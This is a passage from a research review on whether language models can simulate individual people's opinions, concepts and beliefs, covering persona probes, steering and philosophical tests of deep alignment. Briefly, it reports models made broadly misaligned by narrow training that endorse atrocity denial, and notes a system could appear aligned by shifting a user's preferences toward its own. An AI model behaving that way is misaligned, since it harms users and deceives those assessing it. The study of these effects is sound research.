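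$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

Each $\lambda_k$ is the amount of variation along one principal component. With two unrelated questions, both values are 1 and $D$ is 2. If the answers correlate at 0.8, the values are 1.8 and 0.2, and $D$ falls to about 1.2, because the second question adds little to the first.

People's answers had 9.7 effective dimensions ($D$), compared with 5.0 for Gemini and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini. Noise inflates the human figure because random errors on different questions are unrelated. If $D$ is calculated from correlations, and the retest correlation is again 0.7, people's stable views would have about seven dimensions. The simulations would still have fewer, but the gap would be smaller than the published one.

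Suchecki and Florès argue that the models rely on a few cues in the profile. The cue closest in meaning to the question tended to have the most influence. When they withheld the most influential cue, the next one replaced it on 13 of the 15 questions. Personal values accounted for more than half of the predictable part of Gemini's answers and about 70% of GPT-5-mini's, compared with roughly a third for real people. If Denise's profile emphasised security, a model working this way might choose the security-minded answer for her on immigration, policing and rent.

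The simulated answers therefore represented a type of person better than they represented the individual. Their correlation with the estimated typical answer for someone with the same profile was 0.59 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini, but their correlation with the matched respondent's own answers was only 0.28 and 0.26.

A cue can also lead a model to assume details that the profile never mentioned. In Zhang and Ma's example, describing someone as 65 years old may prompt assumptions about their retirement, health and income. Real 65-year-olds vary in all of these, so assuming the usual combination makes the simulated answers more consistent with one another than a real person's would be.

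However, these correlations show which opinions occur together across a sample, not how any one person connects them. If renters in a city tend to support both rent caps and bus lanes, the two opinions will correlate even if no resident sees a connection between them. Denise gives one answer to each question, and a single pair of answers is not enough to calculate a correlation. The flattening still makes simulations of individuals less accurate, because a simulation that favours common combinations of opinion will misrepresent anyone with an unusual one.

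### Which things people judge to be similar

Similarity judgements can describe one person's concepts, because one person can make hundreds of them. In an odd-one-out task, a participant sees three items and picks the one that least fits with the others. Given rent, wages and zoning, Denise picks zoning, because she thinks of rent and wages as things that powerful people decide for everyone else. Her brother picks wages, because the council influences the other two.

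Representational similarity analysis compares whole sets of judgements like these:

1. Researchers obtain a similarity score for every pair of items, either by asking for ratings or by counting how often people keep the pair together in odd-one-out trials.
2. They arrange the scores in a table, with a separate one for each person, group or model.
3. They correlate the scores in two tables. A high correlation means that both treat the same pairs as similar, even if one gives higher scores throughout.

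The table below does this for Denise and her brother, who rate each pair from 0 to 10. The last column is for a model that exactly reproduces their average.

| Pair | Denise | Her brother | Average, and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent and wages | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Rent and zoning | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Wages and zoning | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The siblings' ratings correlate at −0.26, so the two siblings organise the three ideas quite differently. The model correlates at 1.00 with the average of their ratings and at 0.61 with each sibling's own. It therefore looks like a perfect match for people in general and a fair match for Denise, but nothing in it distinguishes her from her brother. In the odd-one-out task, its choice between zoning and wages would be random.

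Researchers can ask a model which of three items is the odd one out, or derive the answer from the numbers it uses to represent each item. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) takes the second approach, calculating which two representations are most similar and treating the remaining item as the odd one out.

### How close models come to people

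On some similarity judgements, small models agree with the majority of people about as often as a typical person does. Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025), in *Cat, Rat, Meow*, used 2,539 questions about which of two words is closer in meaning to a third, each answered by at least 17 people. On average, a person agreed with the majority 82% of the time, compared with 83% for Gemma 2 9B and 82% for Llama 3.1 8B.

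In the example that gave the paper its title, most people said that "meow" is closer to "cat" than "rat" is. The internal representations of every model without instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) favoured "rat". Both answers are reasonable, since a rat is a similar animal and a meow is the sound a cat makes. The models also matched poorly with how divided people were, as the correlation between human agreement and how clearly a model's representations favoured one word was below 0.4.

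A model that gives everyone the same answers can match individual people at most 82% of the time on average, and always choosing the majority's answer achieves this. A simulation of Denise would have to predict her choices better than the majority's answers do to show any knowledge of her own concepts.

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, tested 77 open models on 128 everyday objects, such as a lion, a banjo and a car. They built a map from each model's 35,000 judgements, with similar objects close together. They then rotated, shifted and rescaled each map to best fit a human one, and measured how much of the human map it explained.

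Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor of a good match. Newer, more capable models were not always better, as some open models beat GPT-5.4. Even fastText, a much simpler system that gives every word a fixed list of numbers, matched the human map notably well. Much of the average person's map of everyday objects can evidently be recovered from patterns in ordinary text, without information about any individual.

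Personality traits give a similar result. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) compares two tables of how similar traits are to one another. The human table is based on a public quiz in which people rate fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave. Two traits are similar in it if the same characters score high on both. The other table is based on the activations of a small model, Qwen 2.5-7B, as it wrote responses typical of each trait. Across 385 traits, the two tables correlated at 0.77, or 0.71 after the researchers removed pairs of near-synonyms.

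The limit is much higher here because averaging across raters removes most of their disagreement. When Geng and colleagues split the raters into two random groups, the groups' tables correlated at 0.998. The model had learned a good deal about which traits people associate with one another, but it was still far from matching the average human pattern.

### From the average mind to one person's

Nearly all of this evidence comes from pooled judgements. Studdiford and colleagues' human map combines 4.7 million judgements from 12,340 people, or about 380 each. Geng and colleagues' quiz had 3.4 million raters, but each rated only about 20 combinations of character and trait, while the table of traits covers 73,920 pairs of traits. Nobody gave enough ratings to show how they individually arrange traits. A model could match these averages perfectly and still, like the model in the worked example,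 be no closer to Denise than to her brother.

People differ in how they organise concepts, so the averages are not good enough. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (Durstewitz and Buehler, 2026) cites several studies in which people agreed with their own earlier judgements about a concept considerably more than with other people's. It also cites evidence that people tend to overestimate how widely others share their understanding.

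In one study, 125 people wrote short definitions of nine concepts, including plants, clothing and games, and chose which of two descriptions better fitted their understanding of each. For a plant, one choice was between a tall oak in a wild forest and a small orchid in a pot. A sentence encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers, then predicted that each person would choose the description closest to their definition.

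| Basis of the prediction | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0% |
| Another person's definition | 60.6% |
| The person's own definition | 63.0% |
| The person's own repeated choices | 89.3% |

A person's own definition was a better guide than someone else's by only 2.4 points, so the definitions contained some individual information. The published counts imply that predicting the more popular option for everyone would have been right about 72% of the time, which is better than using the person's own definition.

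Durstewitz and Buehler also report that individual distinctiveness explains 65% to 73% of the variation in how far apart two people's definitions are. Because each person defined each concept only once, this isn't evidence that people's concepts are stable. A single hurried or oddly worded definition would be far from everyone else's and would count as distinctive. A second set of definitions a few weeks later would show how much of the difference lasts.

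This study comes closest to testing individual concepts, but its encoder only measured the distance between texts and did not simulate anybody. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the similarity judgements, word associations or whole belief network of a prompted or fine-tuned model with those of the particular person it simulated.

The related paper *HugAgent* tested single links in a person's beliefs but not how the links fit together. Two people can share many individual links but organise the subject differently.

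In *Individual Text Corpora Predict User-Specific Knowledge*, Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-1.7B relevant passages from web pages in each of 316 people's search histories, then had it predict that person's answers to 36 general-knowledge questions. The model matched 31% of the answers, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. But the participants answered 64% of the questions correctly, so always predicting the correct answer would have matched about twice as many.

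Wigbels and colleagues also describe a 2020 study that trained a separate language model on each person's everyday reading. These models were better than models trained on standard texts at predicting how long the person's eyes would rest on each word. This suggests the texts a person reads can capture something about how they process language. However, reading times don't show how a person groups ideas, and it is unclear whether another participant's model would have worked just as well.

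### The experiment that would test it

A direct test would compare each person's similarity judgements with those of a model simulating that person. The main practical obstacle is the number of judgements. Studdiford and colleagues use a mathematical result to estimate how many a reliable map needs:

$$\text{judgements} \approx n \times d \times \log_2 n$$

Here $n$ is the number of items and $d$ is the number of dimensions in the map. For 128 objects and 30 dimensions, this gives about 26,900 judgements, which would take one person 37 hours at five seconds each. Twenty concepts and five dimensions would need about 430 judgements, or 36 minutes.

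The test should use concepts that people organise differently. Nearly everyone puts a lion nearer to a tiger than to a banjo, so a personal profile can do little to improve predictions about everyday objects. Rent, wages, zoning, debt and policing would be more informative. After a general interview that avoids direct comparisons between the concepts, participants would do the odd-one-out task and repeat it two weeks later. The model would do the same task for each participant, using that person's interview.

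The controls would be the same as for survey answers and beliefs: other participants' average judgements, a demographics-only profile, another participant's interview on the same subjects, and the participant's own repeated judgements.

Researchers would also need to subtract the average similarity of each pair before comparing the person with the model, as Ahn and colleagues do with survey answers. In the worked example, this leaves Denise with +3 for rent and wages, −3 for rent and zoning, and 0 for wages and zoning. Her brother has the same numbers with the signs reversed. The model that matched their average perfectly now has three zeros, so it no longer appears successful.

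The wording of the task could make people appear to have different concepts when they have only understood the question differently. Some might answer by what kind of thing each item is and others by what it reminds them of, as with the rat and the meow. Repeating some trials with more specific instructions would help show whether a difference comes from people's concepts or from how they understood the question.

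Researchers could test fine-tuning in a similar way, by training a model on Denise's judgements about some of the concepts and testing it on the rest. If the model had learned that she groups things by who holds power over whom, it should put medical bills with rent and wages without having seen her judge medical bills. A model that had only memorised her answers would have to rely on general associations, which it would also apply to her brother.

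## What changes inside a model that adopts a persona

Every test so far has compared a simulated person's output with a real person's answers, choices or judgements. Researchers can also examine how a persona changes a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Suppose a model simulating Denise writes that rent caps never slow down building. It might encode the claim as true while it plays her, or encode it as false and write it anyway because she would. The sentence is the same either way, but the model's next reply could differ if someone argues back.

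### How a linear probe works

To train a truth probe, researchers give a model many statements that they have already labelled true or false. They record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token of each statement. They then fit a weight for each number, so that the weighted sum is high for true statements and low for false ones:

$$P(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ is the list of weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. With only two activations, weights of 1 and −1, and $b$ at zero, activations of 3 and 1 would score 2, a probability of 0.88. Activations of 1 and 2 would score −1, a probability of 0.27. Real models have thousands of activations per layer, so a probe can fit chance patterns in its training statements. Researchers therefore test it on statements they left out of training.

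The same method works for other labels. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) describes a probe for political party, trained on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for 190,491 tweets by sitting members of Congress. Given a random Republican tweet and a random Democratic tweet, the probe scores the Republican one higher 93.5% of the time. Such a probe might score Denise's transcript as leaning Democratic, but it isn't trained to distinguish one Democrat from another, because the tweets are labeled only by party.

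A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the label, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers can steer the model by adding the probe's weights to the activations during a run, then check whether the output changes. A truth probe may also track something that usually accompanies truth, such as how familiar a statement sounds. Fine-tuning can change the direction in which a model encodes truth, in which case a probe trained on the original model may give misleading scores.

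### Darwin and the aether

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, chose characters from the past because history provides claims that the character would have accepted and the model has learned are false. They used ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 statements of each kind for each character. Sturgeon and colleagues illustrate the four main kinds with Darwin:

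| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | A substance called the aether transmits light ("era-believed") | The Sun orbits the Earth ("era-false") |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection ("era-true") | The continents drift ("era-disbelieved") |

The main comparison is between the two kinds of false statement, which cover similar topics. If playing Darwin raises the truth score of the aether claim but not of the claim about the Sun, the model isn't treating all falsehoods as more believable.

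The researchers created the characters in four ways, mainly with Llama 3.3 70B:

- A prompt described the character's identity, period, manner and limits of knowledge.
- Up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life appeared in the prompt, without a name.
- Ordinary fine-tuning used 300 answers that Claude Sonnet 4 had written in character.
- Open Character Training started from a short "constitution" describing the character's voice and worldview. Another model wrote replies that followed it, and preference optimisation trained Llama to favour those replies over its own out-of-character ones. Llama then trained on descriptions of itself written as the character.

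For contrast, they trained a model on bad medical advice. Such narrow training can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

When asked about their name, birthplace or occupation, prompted models answered in character every time, and models given ordinary fine-tuning did so 98.4% of the time. The anonymous life facts produced the character only about half the time, mostly for famous people.

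#### Measuring a change in truth

The researchers trained their probes on 800 true and 800 false statements unrelated to the characters. To compare models, they put the scores on a common scale:

$$\text{calibrated score} = \frac{s - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}$$

Here $s$ is a statement's score, and the other two terms are the average scores of known false and known true statements. A typical false statement therefore has a calibrated score of 0 and a typical true one has a calibrated score of 1. The "lift" is how much a statement's calibrated score rises after training. If the aether claim's calibrated score rose from 0.38 to 0.43, its lift would be 0.05.

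They also tested behaviour. In the challenge test, they presented the false claim as the model's own statement and then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether the model defended the claim, retracted it or hedged. In another test, they asked the model a question whose answer depended on the claim.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Lift in truth score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
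|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on a character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that causes broad misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model talk like Darwin but barely changed what it encoded as true. After training, outdated claims believed in Darwin's era scored 0.43, compared with 0.86 for true claims from that era. Most of that 0.43 was present before training, presumably because outdated science sounds more plausible than an obvious error.

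In one published exchange, the fine-tuned Darwin asserted that the aether fills all of space. When challenged, he replied that he was no physicist and "ought not to have spoken with such certainty". The reply might be good acting, since the character description called for modesty and the real Darwin could well have said the same. But the fine-tuned characters defended true claims from their era 65% of the time. Darwin accepted both the aether and natural selection, so modesty alone can't easily explain why the characters gave up their false beliefs so much more often than their true ones. They may have been less sure of some false beliefs, because half of the false beliefs concerned the general knowledge of the period rather than the character's own field.

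#### How far deeper training goes

Open Character Training had a much larger effect on behaviour. Part of this effect was a general tendency to defend claims, because these models also defended 13.5% of era-false claims, compared with 0.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. They also denied facts discovered after the character's time 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

The size of the internal change is less certain. The 0.12 in the table is the rise in era-believed statements relative to era-false ones, at a fairly early layer. At a later layer, the same comparison gives 0.20 for Open Character Training and roughly zero for ordinary fine-tuning. These figures come from probes retrained on each new model. With the original model's probe and scale, the later layer's figure is only 0.04, but recalibrating the scale for that probe raises it to 0.39. All these estimates are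 positive, so some change is likely, but the estimated size depends heavily on how it is measured. On the smaller Qwen 3 8B, the change was 0.09 with a retrained probe.

The misaligned model's lift of 0.28 is more robust, and it was even larger with the original model's probe. It isn't directly comparable, though, because it concerns statements that deny atrocities or praise the people who committed them. The misaligned models also defended harmless false claims at high rates. The contrast mainly shows that the probe can detect a larger change when training produces one.

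#### Whether a good simulation needs to share the belief

Another probe was 95% accurate at distinguishing statements that people of an era would have believed from ones they would have thought false. Its direction was nearly orthogonal to the truth probe's, so the model encodes what people of a period would have accepted separately from what is true. A model could likewise predict Denise's answers by encoding what she thinks about rent caps without encoding it as true.

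This may be enough to predict a survey answer but not to simulate an argument. Among the fine-tuned characters, the truth score of a false claim helped predict whether the model would defend it. The defense rate was about 7% for claims one standard deviation below the average score and 27% for those one standard deviation above. When someone pushes back, what the model encodes as true seems to affect how long it keeps defending the character's view. A simulated Denise might therefore give in sooner on claims that the model encodes as false, even if the real Denise would not.

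### Preferences that change with the persona

Prompts have a clearer effect on how a model values things. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B choose which task to do from pairs such as a maths problem and a story. They converted the choices into a preference score for each task and trained a probe to predict the scores from the model's activations at the end of the task description. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the measured scores at 0.87.

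In this first stage, the model had no persona, so it behaved as its usual helpful Assistant. The researchers then gave it six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and an "evil" character called Damien Kross who enjoys cruelty. They measured each persona's choices and applied the Assistant's probe without retraining it.

Kross's preferences correlated with the Assistant's at −0.146, so the predictions of a probe that only tracked what the Assistant likes should have correlated with his preferences at about the same level. They instead correlated at +0.243. The probe hadn't changed, so the improvement must come from the activations. The model was encoding the tasks Kross prefers partly in the way it normally encodes the tasks the Assistant prefers. The same held for all 42 pairings of a training persona with a different test persona.

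The overlap is limited, since a correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in Kross's preferences. When the researchers trained probes on one persona and tested them on another, neither of them the Assistant, the predictions correlated at 0.67 with the training persona's preferences and only 0.43 with the test persona's.

The probe scored harmful tasks an average of 4.52 points lower than harmless ones with the Assistant, but 1.15 points higher with Kross. A similar probe trained on a separate model that only encodes text didn't show this reversal for the same conversations, so the wording of the prompt probably doesn't explain it. But the reversal appeared only in Gemma, and only at the end of its reply. In the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, the gap shrank without reversing.

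Steering showed that Gemma uses this information. The researchers added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Across the six personas, Gemma chose a task about 5% of the time when they steered strongly against it and about 95% of the time when they steered strongly towards it. They found no comparable effect in Qwen.

One of the smaller tests by Gilg and colleagues is the closest to how researchers simulate real people. They wrote a ten-sentence biography and changed only the last sentence, so that the character found TED talks about AI either fascinating or "painfully dull". The probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 such comparisons on Gemma, and in 26 of 28 on Qwen. A single fact in a profile can therefore have a specific effect inside the model. By analogy, the sentence about Denise's eviction probably changes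 how a model encodes rent caps, although its effect may be weaker than the memory's effect on her.

The evidence is less clear when the character is fine-tuned into the weights. In eleven fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on the ordinary model predicted the characters' preferences better than the ordinary model's own preferences did. But probes were nearly useless when transferred in either direction between the ordinary Qwen-3.5-122B and a version fine-tuned to be a sadist, with correlations of −0.10 and 0.05. Perhaps the larger model keeps characters more separate, or the sadist's training changed it more.

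### Rearranging the relations among concepts

People differ in which ideas they group together, as the previous section described. *Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) tested whether a persona prompt changes the corresponding relations between ideas inside a model. Each prompt was a single sentence, such as "Respond as an American liberal Democrat".

They recorded Llama 3.1 8B's activations for 9,493 common words and built 33 axes, each running between two opposites. For the axis from bad to good, they took ten pairs of opposite words, subtracted the negative word's activations from the positive word's in each pair, and averaged the differences. The cosine between two axes is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

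With no persona, a word's position between "conservative" and "liberal" was almost unrelated to its position between "bad" and "good" (a correlation of 0.02). With the liberal persona, words nearer "liberal" were also nearer "good" (0.75). With the conservative persona, words nearer "conservative" were nearer "good" (0.79).

Each persona unsurprisingly favored its own side, but relations between other concepts changed too. With the conservative persona, "hard" aligned with "good" (a cosine of 0.29) and with "strong" (0.55). With the liberal persona, "hard" was unrelated to "good" and less closely aligned with "strong". "Collective" aligned with "good" for the liberal persona (0.29) but hardly at all for the conservative one.

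Two comparisons suggest that these aren't accidents of one model. Both use the differences between the liberal and conservative cosines for all 528 pairs of axes. These differences correlated at 0.84 on average between pairs of eight models, and at 0.64 on average with the differences between two much simpler word models, one trained on liberal news, podcasts and campaign emails and the other on conservative ones.

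The rearrangement also affects judgements. When the researchers pushed the activations along one axis, the model's ratings of words on other axes shifted too. The shift was usually larger under the persona in which the two axes were more closely aligned (the differences between personas in alignment and in shift had a correlation of 0.69).

#### Contested claims and settled facts

Kozlowski and colleagues also applied truth probes, trained without a persona, to contested political claims. For claims that liberals tend to endorse, the standard probe's median probability of "true" was 86% without a persona, 98% with the liberal persona, and well below 50% with the conservative one. Across types of morality probe, the median probability that a conservative moral stance was acceptable was 3% to 21% with the liberal persona and 67% to 97% with the conservative one.

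On uncontroversial facts, the truth probes in *Persona Perspectives* stayed accurate with both personas, except for one type of probe, whose accuracy fell from 97% to 88% with the conservative persona. A persona may change how a model encodes disputed claims without much effect on settled ones. That could explain why Sturgeon and colleagues found only small changes with outdated physics, where the facts are settled.

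The two teams also recorded activations at different points, Sturgeon and colleagues at the last token of the statement and Kozlowski and colleagues at the last token of the prompt. Activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model replies, may already reflect whether it is about to agree. When Kozlowski and colleagues averaged over the rest of the prompt instead, the liberal and conservative geometries differed in much the same pattern, but only half as much. Some of the apparent change in how the model represents truth could therefore reflect its upcoming answer.

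The prompt's brevity matters most for simulating individuals, because one sentence contains no information about any particular liberal. The new arrangement must therefore come from what the model has learned about liberals in general. This could help explain why simulations built from demographics give answers that are too consistent with one another. Denise might be a Democrat who distrusts the city council. A model that arranges "council", "rent" and "fairness" as liberal campaign emails do would miss her distrust unless something in her transcript overrode that arrangement.

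*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that a trait such as assertiveness has a different internal direction depending on the persona, and that probes and steering trained on the default Assistant may work less well with other personas. Anyone using a probe to check a simulated person would therefore need to confirm that it works while the model is playing that person.

### Similar activations but different text

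Even a close internal match doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. *K/V-Cache Interventions* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used two invented characters, Nurse Reyes, who is terse and deadpan, and Priya, an anxious and apologetic coding graduate. As a model writes, it stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a cache and uses them to produce later tokens. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B answer a question about a dead sourdough starter as Nurse Reyes, and replaced some or all of its cache with results stored during a run as Priya.

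The second column below shows how much closer the model's state near the end of its 32 layers was to Priya's than to the nurse's. The last column is the number of different words divided by the total, so a low figure means a lot of repetition.

| Layers with Priya's cache | Internal closeness to Priya | Priya-like phrases per 100 words | Variety of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle (9–20) | 3.83 | 15.5 | 0.77 |
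| Late (21–31) | 4.09 | 10.5 | 0.39 |
| All | 3.96 | 24.8 | 0.65 |

The three versions were about equally close to Priya internally, but they produced quite different text. Replacing the middle layers gave fairly varied text in Priya's manner, while replacing everything led to repetition such as "three months, three months, three months". The cached values in the middle layers were also similarly close to Priya's, with an alignment of 0.94 after replacing everything and 0.89 after replacing only those layers.

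The experiment is narrow, with one pair of characters, one question and ten short replies per condition. Sun and colleagues measured persona by counting phrases such as "um" and "oh no", so a broken reply could score as more like Priya than a fluent one. Ordinary prompting and fine-tuning also don't involve replacing a cache. The experiment still shows that a measure of internal similarity can miss large differences in behaviour, so a simulation needs tests of both.

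### Richer descriptions and less distinct activations

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, found that adding detail to the profiles of personas they constructed made the personas less distinct inside the model. They started with age and gender, then added education, decision style, background and so on. At each level of detail, they asked every persona the same questions about matters such as advertising and lifestyle, averaged the activations for its replies, and measured the distance between each pair of personas.

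In Qwen-72B, the average distance fell from 14.38 for the simplest personas to 5.90 for the richest. It fell by slightly over half in Llama-3.2-90B and Qwen3-8B. The decline was smaller in models without instruction tuning. Longer prompts don't seem to be the cause, because describing the same attributes at greater length had no consistent effect.

The distance between two personas doesn't by itself measure information, because how easily a probe could tell them apart also depends on how much each one's activations vary from run to run. If the distance halves but that variation falls to a quarter, the personas become easier to distinguish. Shorter distances could also mean that detailed prompts push every persona towards a similar careful, essay-like style.

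Bhattacharyya and colleagues argue that the loss of distinctness harms predictions too. On average, personas with only an age and gender correctly predicted whether brands' posts and similar content would get high or low engagement 61.8% of the time, compared with 52.7% for detailed, model-generated customer profiles. But this test averaged many personas to predict the reaction of a crowd, and the added details described imaginary customers, so it doesn't contradict the finding by Park and colleagues that real interviews greatly improve predictions about the people interviewed. Unlike an invented hobby, Denise's account of her eviction contains information about a real person. The distances between models of real interviewees could therefore change differently as their profiles grow.

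### Characters, types and real individuals

These experiments show that a persona prompt can change how a model values options and relates concepts, not only the words it produces. Steering shows that some of these changes affect the model's choices and judgements, most clearly in Gemma and Llama. Prompting and ordinary fine-tuning change little of what a model encodes as settled fact, though deeper character training appears to change more.

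None of the experiments involved a living person whose own answers the researchers had measured. Kross and Priya are invented, and the liberal and the conservative are types. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) uses activations from many personas to predict a population's preferences. Darwin was real, but language models wrote both the list of what he would have believed and the answers used to train his simulation, so a model could match all of that and still reproduce only another model's depiction of Darwin.

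A control by Sturgeon and colleagues hints at how specific the internal change is to a person. When they put a character's life facts in the prompt, raw truth scores fell for every kind of statement, but less for era-believed statements than for era-false ones. In Llama, the difference was 0.88 points with the right character's facts, 0.67 with mixed facts about the other characters, and about 0.35 with encyclopedia facts. About three-quarters of the effect in Llama therefore didn't depend on whose life the facts described. In Qwen 3 8B, only the right character's facts produced a positive difference, though results varied widely between characters. Even the part that needs the right facts may reflect the character's period rather than the character, because Darwin and Thucydides differ in far more than personality. Comparing two people of the same age, occupation, party and city would be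 a much harder test.

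## What a model would have to show to count as deeply aligned with a person

Researchers mean different things when they call a match between a model and a person "deep". Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively*, mean that the model picks up a user's unstated goals and tolerance for risk. In their example, a user who dislikes sharing their real-time location wants a way to keep their family updated. An app that sends a location pin on each arrival avoids real-time sharing, but it also creates a log of the user's movements, which they would probably dislike for the same reason. Ashkinaze and colleagues contrast deep values with shallow preferences, such as a liking for formal address. They gave people a definition and examples of each, then had them rate pairs of options as deep or shallow. The ratings matched the intended classification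 for 70% of the pairs, so people recognise the distinction but often apply it differently from the researchers.

Neither usage covers how someone changes their mind or organises concepts. A broader working definition would be that a model is deeply aligned with a person to the extent that it reproduces what is distinctive about the person's answers, choices that require sacrifice, changes of mind and judgements of similarity, including in situations unlike those it learned from. Alignment in this sense would be relative to a given time and range of situations.

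Deep alignment comes in degrees under this definition. It does not count if a model agrees with Denise where nearly everyone agrees, or repeats what she has already told it. The definition leaves out what happens inside the model, and people disagree about whether it should.

### The argument that behaviour is enough

The case for ignoring a model's internal workings has four steps:

1. To prefer one thing to another is to be disposed to choose it when both are available.
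2. A model that matches all of a person's dispositions to choose, including in situations that never arise, therefore shares the person's preferences.
3. Tests on held-out questions sample those dispositions.
4. A model that passes enough of these tests therefore probably shares the person's preferences, and there is nothing more to look for inside it.

Step 1 has a well-known problem, which is that choices depend on both wants and beliefs, so different combinations of the two can produce the same choice. The philosopher Ned Block illustrates the role of beliefs in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) with an ice cream cone. Someone who wants the cone will reach for it only if they recognise it as ice cream and don't think, for instance, that accepting it would oblige them to return a favour. Similarly, Denise might support a rent cap because she wants to protect tenants and thinks it would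 work, or because she wants to punish big landlords and doesn't care whether it works.

A defender can reply that these combinations produce different choices in other situations. If a report showed that the cap had failed to keep rents down, only the first Denise would lose interest in it. This reply supports the step only if "all dispositions" includes reactions to new information, which makes the behavioural standard much harder to meet than one based on a questionnaire.

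Step 2 is too strong. A perfect actor could make all of Denise's choices without caring about rent, and a model playing her might not want anything. Matching her choices shows at most that the model represents her preferences accurately, which is enough to predict what she will do.

Step 3 is the weakest in practice. Suppose a model answers $n$ test questions correctly, and they are a random sample of some larger set. The highest error rate $p$ on the whole set that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level, satisfies

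$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so } p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 40 correct answers, the model could still be wrong about 7% of the time. That 7% limit holds only for questions drawn in the same way as those 40, and survey questions are not a random sample of the situations Denise will face. No test samples situations that never arise, so any claim about them is an extrapolation, and how reliable it is depends partly on how the model produces its answers.

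A small model fitted to little data can also succeed in a narrow area. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), small neural networks, each fitted to 20 of one respondent's decisions about allocating kidneys, predicted 82% of that respondent's other decisions. When respondents could also remain undecided, the figure was 76%. Language models given the same 20 examples in their prompts improved little or not at all. The small networks had no general knowledge of illness, fairness or what people deserve, so there is no reason to expect them to predict the same respondents' views on an unrelated subject such as rent.

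### A table that answers like Aunt Bertha

Block's own target was the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever someone says. He imagined a machine that works as follows:

1. Programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keep those in which one side's replies all make sense. To make the replies convincing, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
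2. A questioner types a sentence. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence.
3. The questioner answers. The machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, types the fourth sentence of one of them, and continues in the same way.

Block's machine can respond sensibly to anything, yet he concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. He adds that this holds even if the programmers use a psychological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out exactly what she would say. That version would simulate her well enough to pass every conversational test, but nothing in it connects her opinion of rent with her opinion of wages, except that both are on its list of responses.

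The obvious complaint is that nobody could build it. Block takes an estimate that English has about $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of 20 words, supposes that $10^{15}$ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences in an hour:

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

That is more conversations than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows its lack of intelligence. If so, behavioural tests could in principle expose even this machine.

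The impossible size of the table is useful evidence for judging real models. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes an argument that critics made about a related thought experiment. They argued that a compact program could hold such a conversation only if it represented abstract concepts and could learn and reason. The paper takes no position on whether the program would therefore have a mind, and that question need not be settled here. If a model correctly answers far more open-ended questions about Denise than anyone could have stored, it must have captured some regularity in her.

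The argument works only for questions that the model's developers could not have anticipated. It doesn't work for a fixed questionnaire, because Denise's answers to 500 known questions would fit on a few pages.

The regularity may also have little to do with Denise. A language model can combine what most people say, what people of her age and politics say, and a few sentences from her interview. This mixture is the realistic counterpart of Block's table. It is easy to build and gets many answers right, but it fails where Denise is unusual.

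### Whether values and reasons have to match

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence about those things but poor targets for alignment. Poole and Jahanbakhsh base their system on values for a similar reason. They argue that signals from a person's behaviour are fragmentary and tied to particular situations. On this view, a model that predicts Denise's support for a rent cap has matched a preference her values produced, and it may stop predicting her correctly when her circumstances change.

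*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form preferences partly by interacting with AI systems. If success means satisfying the preferences someone expresses, a system can succeed by changing those preferences. Suppose Denise discusses housing with an assistant every week for a year and ends up agreeing with it about everything. The model would match her views perfectly, but only because her views had shifted towards the model's answers. Researchers can rule this out by recording the model's predictions before the conversations begin.

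Both papers are about how AI systems should treat people, not how to simulate them. Their claim that a match in preferences is incomplete evidence of a match in what underlies those preferences also applies to simulation.

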